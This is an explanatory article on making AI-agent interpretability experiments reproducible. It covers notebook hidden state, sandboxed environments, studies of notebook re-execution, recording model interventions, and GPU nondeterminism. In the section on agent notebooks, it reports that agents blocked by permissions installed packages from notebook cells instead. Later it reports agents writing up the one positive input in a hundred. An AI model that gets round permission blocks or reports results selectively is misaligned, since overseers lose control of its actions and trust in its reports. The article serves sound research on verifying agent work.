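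Freund and colleagues tried FlowBook on 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and it flagged 203 cells. For 62% of them, rerunning either the flagged cell and those below it, or an earlier cell that used an overwritten value, changed a visible output. An AI agent repaired all 203 with small edits. The checks added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell, but that speed depends partly on an efficient way of copying data tables. Interpretability notebooks keep billions of model weights on a GPU, so the checks may slow them down more.

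*Plainbook* (2026) describes a stricter design that always runs cell i from sᵢ₋₁, where sᵢ is the kernel's memory after cell i and s₀ is empty. A cell's result then depends only on its own code and the code above it, so hidden state can't arise. Restarting an ordinary notebook and running it from the top after every change gives the same guarantee, but for the fourteen experiments above this would take 3 + 4 + … + 16 = 133 minutes. A live session followed by a single clean run takes 32 minutes and is a sensible compromise, provided someone does the clean run.

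### Notebooks built for agents

Scribe, Goodfire's in-house research agent, works in a live notebook. It sends code to the kernel as a tool call and gets back the text, error messages and images that a human user would see. The notebook tool that Goodfire released also works with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Goodfire prefers notebooks to scripts partly because they are faster to work with and partly because they keep experiments in order. Its researchers found that agents working with scripts rarely edit an existing file. Instead, they create new versions, leaving a folder of loose image files and near-duplicate scripts with names like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. A checker then has to work out which script produced which image. Scribe saves each experiment as one notebook, named with a timestamp and a short description, so the code sits next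 to its results. This is Goodfire's experience with its own agent, not a measured comparison.

Timestamps show the order of the notebooks, but not the order in which the cells inside them ran. An agent with live access can also change the environment unnoticed. Goodfire has seen agents try to install a package from the command line, get blocked by permissions, and then install it from a notebook cell, where the block didn't apply. Goodfire raises this as a security problem, but it also affects reproduction. If the agent later deletes that cell, the notebook depends on a package that no remaining code installs and that the researcher never listed.

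Seer, a small open-source library for work with interpretability agents, sets up the environment in which the notebook runs. The researcher writes a short program that names the GPU, the target model, the packages, any code repositories and files, and the prompt. Seer then builds a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on a machine rented from the cloud company Modal. The agent runs on the researcher's own computer and works in a notebook inside the sandbox, and Seer saves the notebook to an output folder as the agent works. Seer's developers say that an A100, a common data-centre GPU, costs about $1 to $2 an hour and that a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes.

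Code often runs only on the machine where someone wrote it. Seer avoids this by letting a second researcher start from the same program, helper functions and prompt, then either rerun the notebook or start the agent again. It can also save the state of a sandbox after setup, so that several runs begin from the same point, and hide the target model's name from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to rely on published results about that model.

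For a controlled experiment, the researcher can restrict the agent to a few chosen functions, so that it can, for example, call a patching function but not run arbitrary code in the kernel. This leaves much less room for hidden state, but it also rules out experiments that the researcher didn't foresee.

Seer doesn't fix versions by itself. The examples in its documentation request packages such as `torch` and `transformers` without version numbers, so the same program may install different software next year. The settings identify a target model by its Hugging Face name and a code repository by its address, with no field for a model revision or a commit. Seer also stores a copy of each model for later runs, so if a model's owner replaces the files, one researcher may keep using the old weights while another, with an identical program, downloads the new ones. A user can fix the model and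 repository versions by loading a specific revision in Seer's startup code and checking out a specific commit, but has to remember to do so.

Seer's notebook mode still uses an ordinary kernel, with all its hidden state. The sandbox also makes the work depend on one company, Modal. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, Seer's developers list their heavy reliance on Modal as a risk, since a change in its prices or interface could force them to rework much of the library. Seer can run a notebook locally without Modal, but the notebook then uses whatever is installed on the researcher's machine.

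### How often published notebooks run again

Most of the evidence on re-execution comes from notebooks that people wrote. Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.4 million from GitHub and tried to run the 863,878 Python notebooks whose execution counters gave one clear order. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tested Python notebooks that accompanied research papers and had a standard list of packages. They had used essentially the same method on a smaller set in 2021. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) reran notebooks that had earned a score in a Kaggle competition.

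| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without error | Gave the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues, GitHub | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen, biomedical papers, 2021 run | 4,169 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Samuel and Mietchen, biomedical papers, 2023 run | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Jin and colleagues, Kaggle | 12,106 | 15.8% | 26% |

In the last row, more notebooks counted as reproducible than ran without errors, because Jin and colleagues let each notebook continue past errors and judged only its final score, which a plotting error doesn't affect. Their test was also lenient. They ran a notebook up to ten times and counted it as reproducible unless a statistical test detected a difference from the original score, so a notebook whose scores varied widely could pass easily. If the score never varied, they accepted anything within 10% of the original.

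The 4.0%, by contrast, is probably too low. A printed date or running time is enough to prevent a match, as in Monperrus's test. Pimentel and colleagues also ran the cells in the order of their counters, which fails if the author has deleted a cell that defined something later cells need, and they suggest this may have lowered the rate. Of the notebooks that ran to the end, about 17% matched in their study, compared with 73% in the 2023 biomedical run. Because the figures and the collections differ so much, these studies can't establish how often a notebook that runs will also match its original results.

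The studies do show that most notebooks fail before producing a result to compare. In the 2023 run reported in the journal version of *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, the listed packages failed to install for 5,429 of the 15,817 notebooks. Another 9,100 installed their packages but stopped with an error, and in 6,588 of those cases Python couldn't find or load a package. Only 390 stopped because a variable didn't exist, the error that hidden state typically causes. Pimentel and colleagues met that error in 14.5% of their attempts, about half as often as missing packages. Hidden state can also change a number without causing an error, so these counts understate how common it is.

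Rebuilding an old software environment afterwards works badly. Kaggle no longer offers its software images from more than two years ago, so Jin and colleagues used each notebook's date to choose package versions from that time. The share of notebooks that reproduced fell from 26% to 12%. The date was only a guide to what the author had installed, and some old versions no longer install or conflict with each other. Saving the package versions on the day of the run avoids the guesswork.

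Agents have some advantages at the start, since a researcher can instruct them to list every package. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write 300 small software projects that were completely reproducible, then ran each project on a clean machine. Of these, 68.3% worked on the first run, as did 89.2% of the Python projects. The Python figure is not comparable with the table above, because these were complete projects rather than notebooks, they had no earlier result to match, and newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote them. It does suggest that a clear instruction helps a lot.

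Vangala and colleagues also found that projects typically declared 3 packages but used 37 when they ran. Most of the extra packages are dependencies of other packages, which the installer normally adds automatically. It may install different versions next month, so pinning the 3 declared packages does not fix the versions of the other 34.

Agents can also repair an environment. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test on 54 papers whose archives often lacked packages or used file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code did much better than Codex, which sometimes couldn't get the code to run. The results suggest that the environment was a bigger barrier than the analysis.

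Repairing a notebook can also change the experiment. Jin and colleagues built an agent that fixes old notebooks and, when the score differs from the original, edits the code to bring it closer. The agent restored the scores of 40.1% of 8,210 failed notebooks using GPT-5.2 and 44.9% using GPT-OSS-120b. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 71.5% of GPT-5.2's repaired notebooks still did the same job as the original, compared with 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's. An agent that repairs an interpretability notebook should be free to fix imports and file paths but, as in a reimplementation, shouldn't see the reported results.

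### From the live session to a clean run

Before the agent's first experiment, the researcher pins the environment, which means recording exact versions so that a later installation uses the same ones. For packages, the researcher can save a full list of installed versions, including indirect dependencies, or save a container image, a file that holds the whole software environment. The list is smaller and easy to read, but the image also preserves the system libraries. For the target model, the researcher records the name and the revision of the weights. The researcher also saves a copy of the data and its checksum. Agents install packages as they work, so the researcher should save the package list again at the end and compare it with the first.

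The next step is to restart the kernel and run every cell from the top. Doing this in the same environment clears the hidden state and, in the example of fourteen experiments, takes another 16 minutes of GPU time. Using a fresh environment also reveals missing packages and any dependence on files that existed only on the first machine. According to Seer's documentation, obtaining a GPU takes about 30 seconds and downloading a small model for the first time takes about two minutes, so a fresh environment adds little to the cost. At Seer's prices, the whole run would cost well under a dollar. A clean run can be shorter than the original session because the GPU isn't idle while the agent decides what to try next.

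When an experiment takes days, a full second run may be impractical. The researcher can instead rerun everything on a small part of the data, which shows that the code works but can't confirm the reported number. Another option is to load saved intermediate results and recompute only the last steps, which can confirm the final calculation but doesn't test the slow earlier steps. Either is better than no check, provided that the notebook states which parts ran.

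The checker should save the clean run to a new file, because overwriting the old notebook would destroy the outputs needed for comparison. Comparing the two files takes no GPU time. Checking only the numbers in the report is quicker, but checking every output helps to locate the first difference. For the notebook with the deleted cell, both files show twenty sentences but differ at the last cell, so the search for the cause can start between those two points. It's usually best to stop the run at the first error, since a failed cell may leave an older value in place for later cells to use.

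Once the results agree, or the researcher has explained why they don't, the experiments behind the report can go into a short final notebook. For the claim about head 9.9, it would need the patch from the Tom and Anna sentence and the loop over the dataset. Loading takes two minutes and each experiment takes one, so a reader could run it in 4 minutes instead of 16. The agent can write this notebook, but its new code may contain mistakes, so it needs its own clean run, and its numbers have to come from that run rather than the old report. Pimentel and colleagues advise loading all packages at the top and referring to data files by their path within the project folder rather than their full path on one computer.

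The exploratory notebook should stay in the archive exactly as the agent left it, which takes some disk space and no GPU time. Goodfire has seen agents write up the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. A final notebook built around that input would run from top to bottom without errors, and only the exploratory notebook and the transcript would show the other ninety-nine.

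## Saving interventions on the model as reusable code

A notebook that runs from top to bottom repeats the experiments as the agent wrote them. Someone who wants to apply the patch on head 9.9 to new sentences, or check it with different software, needs a description of the intervention that makes sense outside the notebook and specifies which numbers inside the model it replaced, at what point, and with what.

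### How a hook changes a running model

PyTorch, the software library behind most open language models, runs a model as a series of named modules, such as one layer's MLP. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module. Whenever that module runs, PyTorch calls the hook and gives it the tensor (a block of numbers) passing through. The hook can copy the tensor or overwrite part of it. After an overwrite, every later layer computes with the new values.

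*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a hook that sets three of the numbers inside an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

In TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, the invented agent's patch on head 9.9 could look like this:

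```python
name = "blocks.9.attn.hook_z"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)

def patch(z, hook):
    z[:, 14, 9, :] = cache[name][:, 14, 9, :]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(destination, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
```

The name on the first line identifies a hook point, a place where TransformerLens lets researchers read or change a tensor. The four indices in the square brackets stand for the prompt, the token, the head and the numbers in that head's output. The code patches token 14 rather than 13 because TransformerLens adds a start marker by default.

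### Putting the effect on a common scale

A drop of 1.2 in the logit difference means more on a sentence that starts at 2 than on one that starts at 6. Researchers therefore often place the patched result on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All the terms are logit differences between the same two names in the same order. Suppose the clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence, where the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than for "John". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right answer is "John" and the difference is −3.3. Copying head 9.9's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference to −1.6. The normalised effect is (−1.6 + 3.3) / (3.5 + 3.3) = 1.7 / 6.8 = 0.25, so this head alone restores a quarter of the behaviour. The effect is 0 when a patch changes nothing and 1 when it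 fully restores the clean difference, but it can also fall outside that range.

The invented agent patched in the other direction, from the Tom and Anna sentence into the Mary and John sentence, and the difference fell from 3.5 to 2.3. If "Mary" trails "John" by 0.1 on the Tom and Anna sentence, the formula gives 2.4 / 3.6 = 0.67, which here means that two-thirds of the behaviour survived the patch. A reader who assumed the first direction would think that head 9.9 restores two-thirds of it.

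The result also depends on whether the code averages the effects of each sentence or averages the logit differences before applying the formula. Suppose one sentence has a clean difference of 4, a corrupted difference of −4 and a patched difference of −2, which gives an effect of 0.25. A second sentence has differences of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.3, which gives an effect of 0.8. Averaging the two effects gives 0.53, but averaging the logit differences first gives 0.31. Averaging the effects lets sentences with a small gap between the clean and corrupted differences dominate the result.

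### What the record of an intervention contains

| Item | Entry for the invented patch | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | `openai-community/gpt2` and the revision of the weights | The owner may replace the files under the same name |
| Library and weight processing | TransformerLens version, loading function and settings | The same hook point may hold different numbers |
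| Hook point and layer | `blocks.9.attn.hook_z` | `hook_z` holds 64 numbers per head, while `hook_result`, one step later, holds 768, so a vector saved from one doesn't fit the other |
| Head and token position | Head 9; token 14, "to", counting the start marker | The patch lands on the wrong word |
| Prompts | The Tom and Anna sentence as source, the Mary and John sentence as destination | Nobody can tell the direction or rebuild the replacement |
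| Replacement | The head's output at "to" in the source | A reader may use zero or an average instead |
| Other active interventions | None | A second change to the model may alter the effect of the first |
| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" at the last token; how to average | The same patch may look large or negligible |
| Controls | Patching the head's own output back in; the same patch on a head outside the circuit | Nobody can tell a specific effect from general damage |

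The first control tests the code by writing a head's own output back into the same run. If the prediction changes, the hook has a bug.

Getting one row wrong can reverse the conclusion. If a second researcher ran the code above with position 13, the patch would apply to "drink". The model makes its prediction at "to", so the patched value could affect the prediction only if a head in layer 10 or 11 moved it there. The effect would probably be close to zero, and the researcher might conclude the original finding was false.

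A record can just as easily omit whether an ablation used zero or the mean. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 2.0 on one sentence and by 1.8 on average. Ignoring effects on later layers, setting its output to zero lowers the difference on that sentence by 2.0, but substituting its average output lowers it by only 0.2. The record therefore also needs the sentences used to compute the average.

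Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give examples from a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They tested the circuit on 99 sums that the model got right. Zeroing the MLP in layer 20 lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while a form of mean ablation lowered it by 19 points.

The choice of metric had a larger effect. Attention head L15H3, in layer 15, carries the third number to the end of the sum. When Khan and colleagues patched in its output from a sum with a different third number, the logit for that other sum's answer rose by 0.73, but the model switched to that answer on only 2% of the prompts. An agent that measured logits would therefore report an effect where one that counted answers might report almost none.

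Other active interventions affect a test's result most when components can compensate for each other. Zeroing another head, L15H31, lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%, but with L15H3 already zeroed, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%. An ordinary PyTorch hook stays attached until someone removes it. If an agent zeroed L15H3 in a notebook and forgot to remove the hook, its next test would make L15H31 look far more important than it is in the intact model. `run_with_hooks` avoids this by removing its hooks after each call.

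Controls helped Khan and colleagues identify what each head carries. Another head in layer 15 attends mainly to the second number. Accuracy fell to 46.5% when they cut its link to that number, but cutting its links to the other two numbers had no effect. Without those two controls, the drop would have shown that the head matters but not what it carries.

### Plain hook code in TransformerLens

The simplest way to save an intervention is to keep its hook code. A hook can do anything that PyTorch can, so an agent can run experiments that no library developer planned for, and the reader can see the exact line that changed the model. Haklay et al. and Khan et al. both built their agents' tools on TransformerLens.

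The drawback is that the same code can do different things under different versions of the library. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models. The older loader copied a model's weights into TransformerLens's own implementation and, by default, rearranged them to make analysis easier. TransformerBridge wraps the original Hugging Face model and leaves its weights alone. The rearranged model gives the same probabilities as the original, apart from rounding, but many of its intermediate values differ.

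One of the old loader's steps shifted the logits so that they averaged zero. Suppose a patch raises the logit of "Anna" by 1.9, that of "Tom" by 0.1 and the average over the whole vocabulary by 0.3. With the old loader, the changes for the two names would be 1.6 and −0.2. Anna's logit minus Tom's rises by 1.8 either way, so the update affects individual logits but not the differences between them.

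Another step affects zero ablation. Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector to the information it moves. Because a head's attention weights add up to one, this vector has the same effect on every prompt. The old loader moved it out of the heads into a constant that the model adds afterwards. Zeroing head 9.9 therefore removes the head's share of this constant with the new loader but not with the old one. Patching and mean ablation are unaffected because the constant is the same in both runs.

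According to TransformerLens' migration guide, old code still runs in version 3 if it keeps the old loader. Changing only the line that loads the model is risky because the old hook names still work, so the experiment runs without an error but on weights that haven't had the old processing. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores that processing. Comparing logit differences on unpatched prompts wouldn't reveal the change, so the record should also include a few raw logits and some values from the hook point.

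Larson plans to remove the old loader in the next major version, which may also drop the old hook names. Code that depends on them would then stop with an error, which is easier to notice than a changed number.

### Configurations in pyvene

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an intervention in a more structured way, as a short list of settings that includes the layer, the component and the type of change. Users can save this configuration and share it on Hugging Face. Configurations are easy to compare line by line, and a program can check many of them for missing settings. The documentation for graphpatch, a competing library, lists this format among pyvene's strengths.

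The configuration may still be incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' first example, it specifies that the output of the layer 0 MLP should be replaced. The user passes the prompt, the token position, the three dimensions to change and the zeros that replace them in a separate function call. Someone who saved only the configuration would lose these details. Users can store a constant replacement value in the configuration, but this is optional.

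The position in that call is 3, which a comment in the code describes as the "3rd token". Because pyvene counts from zero, position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain" in "The capital of Spain is". A reader who rewrote the experiment from the comment would intervene on "of" instead.

pyvene also handles cases that are awkward with plain hooks. In a recurrent model, which runs the same module again at every step, an ordinary hook fires each time, while pyvene can restrict the change to one step. Some interventions contain numbers learned through training, and those need to go into the saved file too. A user can also define a new type of intervention, but it is a Python class, so its code has to accompany the configuration.

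### Intervention graphs in NNsight

NNsight lets a researcher write ordinary PyTorch code and save the experiment separately from the model. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the researcher writes the intervention inside a marked block, and NNsight runs nothing until the block ends. It first converts the code into an intervention graph, a set of operations with links showing which results feed into which. Some links read activations from the model and others write new values back. The graph can't contain loops, so a patch can't use layer 20's output to change layer 5 in the same run.

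NNsight can store the graph as text and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on its own machines. This helps most when the checker can't run the target model. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, but a checker using NDIF needs only NNsight and access to the service. If the researcher and the checker use the same hosted model, differences in their results are also unlikely to come from their own computers. But this works only if NDIF still offers that model with the same weights.

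Saved intervention graphs may not work with later versions of the software. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, version 0.6.2 captures the researcher's code, runs it in a separate thread, and pauses that thread until the model computes the value the code needs. Archiving the source code and the library version is therefore safer than relying on a graph file from 2024.

nnsight's *Changelog* (2024) records that an earlier update changed `.input` to return only a module's first input instead of all of them. Old code that used `.input[0][0]` to get the first input could now return the values for the first token of the first prompt, without raising an error.

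For a small model such as GPT-2, hook code with fixed library versions and a plain-text copy of the record are probably enough. If changes to the library break the code beyond repair, someone can still rewrite the hook from the record. NNsight is more useful for models that few people can run, and pyvene suits a large set of similar interventions.

### HyVE's written plans

An agent can record an intervention accurately even if the intervention doesn't test its claim. Khan and colleagues built HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that writes a plan for each test before it writes the code. HyVE starts with a circuit that someone has already located and works out what each component does.

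In one of Khan and colleagues' tasks, a small model reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". HyVE first observed that one MLP's output differed sharply between "x" and other letters, and proposed that this MLP detects "x". To test this, it swapped the MLP's output between an "x" and another letter in both directions, and reported normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99. The published walkthrough doesn't give a formula for these numbers. Khan and colleagues take them as evidence that the MLP is necessary, so the numbers probably measure how much of the output changed, with 1 meaning all of it.

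Each plan has fields for the goal, the procedure, the required hooks or tensors, and the expected result. HyVE then writes and runs the code, in up to five attempts, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If it doesn't, HyVE tries another, up to three. Each attempt runs in a fresh process, so variables and leftover hooks don't carry over.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, their set of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The circuits come from small transformers that implement known programs, so the right answers are known. Khan and colleagues left out the task with the two names because the model driving the agent might have memorized the published answer.

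| Driving model | Share of code runs without an error | Soundness of plans, 0–2 | Score for component descriptions, 0–1 | Share of tasks described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Most failures arose during validation. The first three models each proposed hypotheses that fully matched their observations for 16 of the 17 sampled components. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that usually ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. Common errors included tensors of the wrong shape, incorrect use of TransformerLens and positions counted without the start marker. The soundness scores are the least certain figures in the table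 because they come from the same 17 components and the two human raters often disagreed.

### Checking the code against the plan

A saved plan lets a reader judge a test before running it. In the task of counting "x" tokens, HyVE claimed that an attention head gives extra attention to those tokens. It planned to replace the head's output with an average and check whether the model's answers got worse. They would get worse whichever tokens the head attended to, so the test couldn't support the claim. The claim was also wrong, because the head attends evenly to all the letters so far.

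The reader can then compare the code with the plan, as they would with the reasoning in a transcript. The code to check is the version that finally ran, because HyVE can rewrite its code after an error without revising the plan.

Recording the expected result in the plan also makes it harder to change the explanation afterwards. While studying the addition circuit, HyVE predicted that removing one head in layer 16 would lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall, so HyVE rejected its hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup for two others. It then removed all three heads, and accuracy fell further than when only the other two were removed. A reader can see from the plans that the backup explanation came second and passed its own test.

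HyVE's plans would be stronger if their predictions included numbers. A "significant" drop could mean 5 points or 50, and an agent that has seen the result can easily decide that it qualifies. A prediction such as "at least 20 points" would set the threshold before the experiment runs. The record also needs to include HyVE's verdict on each hypothesis, because after three failures the agent keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

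Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the target model in only 15 of the 31 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the target model.

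## Allowing for random and numerical variation in the replayed experiment

A checker with the right code, prompts and weights can still get a slightly different number from the one in the agent's notebook, because rounding can change with the GPU, the software version or the number of sentences the model processes together. If the experiment picks its sentences at random, a new selection also changes the result, usually by much more. The checker needs to know how large these variations are before deciding that a replay has failed.

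### Why the order of addition matters

Models store their numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds that to 1230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

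The order changes because of how GPUs divide their work. A GPU kernel (unrelated to the kernel that runs a notebook) is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU kernel that adds up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only row, the GPU kernel splits it between two processors, which compute a + b and c + d, and then adds the two results. If there are four rows, both processors have enough to do without splitting any, so one processor adds the whole first row as ((a + b) + c) + d. The total for the first row can therefore depend on how many other rows the GPU is adding, even though those rows aren't part of the sum.

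A different GPU or a new version of a library may also divide the work differently.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab argued that GPU timing is not the main cause of varying outputs in served models, though it is a common explanation. A GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order, and if a GPU kernel adds each result as it arrives, the total varies from run to run. According to the lab, the kernels that compute a language model's predictions almost never add numbers this way. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit.

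Changing the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, changed the result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each version gave the same answer every time, but the two answers for that row differed by up to 1,669. That gap is unusually large because the test added products as large as a million.

When a company serves a model to many users, it groups requests that arrive together into batches. The same batch gives the same output, but a user can't see or control which other requests are in the batch, so to the user the output appears to vary at random.

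To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B. It set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

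Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the GPU kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each row's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, because the new kernels still ran on many processors at once.

One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests one at a time and then in varying batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none of the text after it did. This problem affects an experiment that changes an activation and then scores a page of generated text, but not one that measures the logits for "Mary" and "John" after a fixed prompt, which involves no generation.

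### Running the target model locally

Most replayed experiments on a small target model run on the checker's own GPU, with no other users. If the checker processes the same twenty sentences in the same batch, with the same GPU type and software versions, the results should normally match exactly, so any difference, however small, deserves investigation.

A checker can easily change the batch by accident. One with a smaller GPU might process the twenty sentences in four groups of five. Another might test a single odd-looking sentence and get a slightly different value than in the full batch. Shuffling the sentences within a batch is usually harmless. Gond and colleagues found that the results of standard GPU kernels for matrix multiplication depend on the batch size but not on a row's position in the batch, as did Zhao and colleagues. To test one sentence under the original conditions, the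 checker can fill the other nineteen places with dummy sentences of the right length.

Activations saved while the model was writing need similar care. A model processes the prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time. If the agent saved activations while the target model wrote a 50-token answer to a 100-token prompt, a checker who feeds in all 150 tokens at once may get slightly different values, because the two methods group additions differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference using the same token counts.

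Some methods can give different results between runs even when the batch stays fixed. To save time, researchers often estimate the effects of thousands of patches from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that some fast software for this pass adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can vary. PyTorch has a setting that enforces deterministic operations, which is worth turning on for these experiments.

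The model that drives the agent usually runs on a shared service, so its outputs can vary with the load. This adds to the variation in the agent's choices when someone runs the agent again, but doesn't affect a replay that uses the agent's stored responses. A target model on a shared service could have the same problem if the service batches different users' experiments together.

A replay on different hardware can't be expected to match the original exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. That study measured long written solutions, where one changed token can alter the final answer, so the figure doesn't apply to a single patching measurement. The 2026 paper also presents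 ReproFuse, a system that gives identical results on different types of GPU by restricting them to standardised arithmetic.

### The cost of deterministic serving

Researchers who run their own server for the driving model, or for a large target model, can remove the effect of batching. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, has a deterministic mode built on the batch-invariant GPU kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports fifty runs of each test. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one distinct output in every test.

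The deterministic mode is slower because it can't adapt to the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests running together. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to slower GPU kernels, and the speed fell by 56%, to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, only for the requests that need deterministic answers, and rolls back when the two versions differ.

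CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary GPU kernels but controls the batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch to a fixed size while the model generates its answers. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast GPU kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the serving program chooses between them based on batch size. Their system, Detent, fixes that choice in advance.

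| Measured by | Setting | Batch-invariant mode | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.6 | |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.34 on average | |
| Zhao and colleagues | One step of writing, 32 requests | 4.6 | 1.7 (CoRun) |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | 1.39 to 1.49 | 1.04 to 1.05 (Detent) |
| Xin and colleagues | 70B and 30B models, four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 | 1.04 to 1.17 (Detent) |

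Each figure is the running time divided by that of the ordinary mode. LMSYS and Xin and colleagues roughly agree about SGLang's deterministic mode on one GPU, so it is fair to expect a slowdown of a third to a half there. The results for CoRun and Detent, which come from their own developers, suggest that the slowdown will soon be a weak reason for leaving determinism off.

Determinism has a narrow meaning in all this work. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only for the same hardware, software and number of GPUs, and Detent's guarantee has similar limits. Users of commercial services generally can't turn on deterministic inference. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that setting a seed usually doesn't remove this variation in a managed service, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, while batching changes the probabilities themselves.

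A checker should expect the average over a dataset to repeat more closely than the result for any one prompt. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B 1,319 school mathematics problems under three different loads, using SGLang's ordinary settings. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### When rounding hides an effect

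Larger models often run in bfloat16, which takes half the memory of float32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 values grow with the size of the number, and between 16 and 32 they are 0.125.

Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "Mary" from 18.30 to 18.20. The nearest bfloat16 value to both is 18.25, so the recorded effect is zero. If the logit instead falls from 18.36 to 18.26, the computer rounds the first to 18.375 and the second to 18.25, giving an effect of 0.125. The true effect is 0.1 in both cases. Converting the finished logits to float32 doesn't restore the digits lost in rounding.

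An effect can also disappear before it reaches the logits. If a value in the residual stream is 20 and a head adds 0.05 to it, bfloat16 rounds the sum back to 20, so later layers receive the same value as if the head had added nothing.

Averaging over many prompts recovers some of the precision lost to rounding. If the logits fall at random points between the available values, a true drop of 0.1 appears as 0.125 on about 80% of prompts and as zero on the rest, which averages to 0.1. But this works only if the prompts vary enough, because repeating one prompt in the same batch gives the same rounded value every time.

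Float32 is the better solution where memory allows. Its values between 16 and 32 are about 0.000002 apart, and GPT-2 small's weights take up only about half a gigabyte in float32. Float32 results also depend less on the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which reordering a sum changes the result in bfloat16 but not in float32.

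Formats with even fewer bits can make an experiment fail entirely. According to *PAHQ* (2025), a naive 8-bit version of an automated circuit search rounds any effect smaller than the format's smallest step to zero. The cutoff for counting a connection as important is probably smaller than that step, so the search can't distinguish an effect just above the cutoff from no effect.

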